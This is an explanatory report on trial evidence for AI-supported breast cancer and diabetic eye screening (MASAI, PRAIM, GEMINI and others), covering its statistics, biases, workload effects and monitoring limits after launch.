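The best field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

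*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes routing based on scores from a program called Transpara. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Examinations the program could not process went to standard double reading. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's examinations to read, so they knew which arm they were working on.

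The table combines the final results with detection and workload figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and case counts from *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
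| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI arm, the same reduction as in the interim analysis.

#### Why the trial waited two years

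Doctors biopsy only the women they recall, so the results from the day of screening don't show which cancers the readers missed. A missed cancer appears later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next screen, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening.

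Leaving out interval cancers makes any reader look better. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, studies that counted only cancers found at screening reported a prevalence of 0.64% to 0.71%, while those that also counted interval cancers reported up to 1.22%. Interval cancers are still an imperfect measure of mistakes, since some grow after the screen. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

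#### A margin met narrowly

MASAI mainly tested whether AI support was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. Lång and colleagues set this margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing possible harm against the reduction in reading. At the control arm's rate, that would allow 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

The new method passes if the whole 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates lies below 1.2. A standard approximation gives

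$$0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} \approx 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18,$$

which matches the published interval. The trial passed, but two more interval cancers in the AI arm would have pushed the upper limit to about 1.21. With roughly 90 interval cancers per arm, a trial of two equally good methods would pass only about a quarter of the time. A 10% margin would need nearly a million women in each arm for an 80% chance of passing.

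Passing does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. ecancer reports a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase ($p$ = 0.41), and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the fall as non-significant. Women in the AI arm also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59 in the control arm. However, the approximation above gives a range of 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio between the arms, which includes 1 (no difference), and Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

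#### More cancers found, slightly fewer missed

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It was 338 of 420 in the AI arm and 262 of 355 in the control arm. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each arm, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI arm. Screening would have found some of these in a later round, some might never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

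The sensitivity figure counts all the extra cancers as successes. If the AI arm had contained 355 cancers like the control arm, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of 76.9% instead of 80.5%. Most of the extra detections were invasive cancers (270, against 217 in the control arm). The AI arm also had more in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the main concern about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase in in situ cancers was high-grade disease, with no increase in the lowest grade.

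#### What MASAI cannot show about routing

The AI arm changed several things at once. The program routed examinations, showed radiologists the risk score, and marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 to 10. Radiologists were also instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

Routing probably explains little of the rise in detection, because no examination received more routine readings than it would have had under double reading. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 among the women in the AI arm. Good routing could keep most of those 23 detections while dropping most second readings. The 76 extra cancers must have come largely from the marks, the scores, the recall instruction or chance. Routing may still have helped by putting high-risk examinations,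 where cancers are less rare, on a separate list, which may have made radiologists more alert.

Separating these effects would take four arms: marks and routing together, marks alone, routing alone, and neither. A capacity-matched arm would also give second readings to a random tenth of examinations. MASAI had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot establish complementarity. Every examination was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial did not test automatic decisions. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly experienced.

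*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that isolates one step. The trial approached women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%, then randomised those who agreed to an MRI scan or no scan. Both groups have high scores, so the difference in their outcomes measures what the scan adds. The main outcome, advanced cancer within 27 months, again takes time to measure. In the worked example, the service already picks 400 of the 1,000 band C cases at random for specialist review, so it could run the same kind of experiment by finding the right answers for a sample of the other 600.

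### PRAIM and the problem of choice

PRAIM was larger than MASAI, but its radiologists chose when to use the AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

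The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal in the worklist before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read those examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it was better for examining suspicious images. The AI group therefore received more of the easy cases, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

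They adjusted for the normal tag and for which radiologists read each examination, giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have fallen into either group.

| Outcome per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

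After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), easily meeting the study's 10% margin. The adjustment also changed the recall rate with AI from higher to slightly lower, so the conclusion about recalls depends heavily on the statistical model. The researchers also checked for an effect where none should exist and found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval (−9.9% to 11.6%) was too wide to rule out a bias two-thirds the size of the main result.

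One part of PRAIM gives clearer evidence, because the radiologist judged first. If a radiologist called an examination unsuspicious and the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. It was unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had correctly flagged cancer, because results on interval cancers were not yet available.

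Eisemann and colleagues also simulated automatic decisions for the 56.7% of examinations with a normal tag. In the simulation, detection stayed 16.7% above the control group's and recalls fell by 15%. Radiologists had found 20 cancers among the 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, about one in 7,700, and full automation would have missed those at screening. Automation would cut readings by 56.7% but reading time by only about 43%, because normal-tagged examinations took 39 seconds on average and the others took 67. Measuring reviews instead of minutes in a field test can therefore overstate the time saved.

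### Comparisons with the AI alone

PRAIM's method grew out of a retrospective study that did test the AI alone. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the study used nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. The AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. This combination did better than either the AI or an average radiologist alone. However, the German programme uses two readers, so beating one radiologist is a lower standard than beating current practice.

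CoDoC, a deferral method published in 2023, is at the same stage of research. It learned from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic AI's score and when to defer to a clinician. The test used existing records, so it could not show how clinicians would behave once the method chose their cases. Existing records also have selective labels because, as Eisemann and colleagues point out, usually nobody investigated the women whom only the AI flags.

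A paired study can avoid some of these problems. In ScreenTrustCAD, which AuntMinnie describes as prospective and population-based, the AI and radiologists read the same examinations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists ScreenTrustCAD's strategies as one radiologist plus AI, two radiologists plus AI, and AI alone. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

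*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's AI alone with the first human reader on 115,973 NHS mammograms. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the reader. Both figures are lower than MASAI's because the 39-month follow-up included many more later cancers. Sensitivities are comparable only between arms with the same follow-up.

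The AI's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the reader. That met the study's 5% non-inferiority margin but means about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it affect care. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed recalibration. A silent run like this is a low-risk first stage for any field test because it exposes such faults before decisions depend on the system.

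### Less favourable results from 2026

The GEMINI evaluation in the Aberdeen area of Scotland shows how much a saving depends on the details of the workflow. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) specified 17 workflows in advance and assessed them on 10,889 women. All the women had standard double reading, and readers saw the AI's opinion only if it suggested a recall and they had decided against one.

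That happened 1,345 times. Further review led to 55 recalls and 11 additional cancers, a 10.4% increase on the 106 that double reading had found. But this live part of the system raised the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The workload fell only in simulations in which the AI replaced some second readings. The main combined workflow would have cut readings by up to 31% with recalls almost unchanged. Several other combinations raised recalls by 2.7% to 12%, and the workflow with the largest reduction, 44%, missed one cancer that double reading had found.

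The 31% saving holds only if one person settles each disputed case. The service used two or three, which reduces the saving to 25% or 19%. There was also no comparison in which radiologists took a second look at 1,345 cases chosen some other way, so the 11 cancers do not measure how much the AI's selection helped.

A software session that timed out after 30 minutes of inactivity kept 29% of eligible women's images from being sent to the AI, and the AI's exclusion rules removed 10% of the rest. If the examinations removed by those rules still need two readers, a 25% saving falls to about 22% across the whole service. A trial that reports results only for the cases the system could process will overstate the gain to the service.

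The supplier had recommended recalibrating the AI before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented it. The AI then flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. That gives a team of fixed size about an eighth more cases to review. Three-year data on interval cancers are not yet available, so GEMINI cannot yet show whether finding 11 more cancers reduced the number missed.

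### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic eye screening already has the tiers that a routed service needs. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* describes NHS-style grading in which a second grader checks all the positives and a random 15% of the negatives. An AI could replace the first grader while the other tiers, including the random check, stay as they are.

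These records are a poor standard for testing the AI because only one person has seen most of the negatives. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients need referral and the first grader misses 50. The 15% check would catch about eight, leaving 42 patients with the wrong label. If the AI correctly flagged 34 of them, all 34 would count as false alarms. Experts should therefore regrade the cases where the AI disagrees with the recorded label, and a random sample of those where it agrees.

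Recent studies collect fresh human grades, though they differ in how good a standard these provide:

- In Denmark, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* had two ophthalmologists grade the images separately, neither seeing the other's assessment or the AI's.
- *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, from Italy, used one ophthalmologist who could not see the AI's output. The photographs could not reliably show disease of the macula, the centre of the retina, so the accuracy figures leave out that threat to sight.
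- In India, *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* describes human grading of images from a benchtop camera in health centres and AI grading of images from a smartphone-based camera in the community. A difference in results between the two could come from the camera or the setting.

*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot in Oslo, found that the AI generally agreed with human consensus but sometimes missed relevant cases. Under tiered grading, missed cases matter more than false alarms because another grader checks every positive but only a sample of the negatives.

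Agreement with a grader does not show how the combined service performs. A field test could randomise clinics to have either an AI or a trained grader grade first, with the same second and third tiers and the same number of second gradings in both groups. It would compare days to referral, graders' time, and the amount of sight-threatening disease that emerges over the following year or two. The limit on delay could follow *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, which calls for grading centres to return results within ten working days and send immediate alerts for the most urgent findings.

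### What to measure after launch and when to stop

A benefit seen in a pilot can last. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that using AI as an extra reader raised early detection by 5% to 13%, and that the results from two pilot phases held up in daily practice. A service must keep measuring to know whether its own benefit lasts, and it should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the system. The limits below are for the worked example.

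| Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 300 audited band A decisions, every four weeks | Nine or more | Stop automatic decisions for the affected types of case |
| Cases scored into bands C, D and E in a week | More than 1,610 | Look for changed inputs and recalibrate |
| Cases the system cannot process | More than reviewers can absorb | Return to the previous software |
| Serious errors that surface later | Two of the same kind in a month | Send that kind of case to people while investigating |
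| Gain from specialist review in band C | Zero or less over a quarter | Move those reviews elsewhere |
| Errors compared with riskiest-first routing | No benefit in a test of the planned size | Switch to the simpler rule |

The first limit, nine errors in an audit, has to allow for repeated checks. At the normal error rate of 1%, only about one audit in 260 reaches it, so the chance of a false stop in a year is 5%. If the error rate rises to 3%, each audit has a 54% chance of reaching the limit, and the chance that at least one of two audits reaches it is 79%. A limit of eight would catch the fault sooner but raise the yearly chance of a false stop to about 14%.

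The second limit can give the earliest warning because it can be checked before the right answers are known. Bands C, D and E normally receive 1,500 cases a week, and chance alone would rarely add more than 107. Like any check on inputs alone, this limit can miss reliability drift, so the service still needs the audit.

MASAI set its own limit for a safety analysis planned for after 80,000 women had enrolled: the AI arm had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. Healthcare in Europe explains that the existing programme found five per 1,000 and that single reading might lower the rate. The AI arm found 6.1, so the trial continued. The limit would have allowed a loss of two in every five cancers found at screening, which is too loose for routine use. A routine service could apply a stricter limit by checking its detection rate every few months and setting the minimum just below the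 range expected from chance.

The service should add later outcomes, such as interval cancers, chargebacks and successful appeals, to the same records and link each one to the version of the system that made the decision. PRAIM's software was updated ten times during the study, including three updates to the AI models, so its results are an average over several systems. Before switching to a new version, a service can run it alongside the old one without acting on its output. It can also keep a small random share of cases under the former practice for comparison. In the worked example, keeping 5% of cases under specialists-only review would add between one and two errors a week.

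A screening programme can stop using the combined system only if people are available to take over. If it cut its staff to match the AI arm's workload, it would have capacity for only 56% of the readings that double reading requires. It should keep access to the remaining capacity, through retained staff or an agreement with another centre, at least until the interval cancers from its first two years are known.
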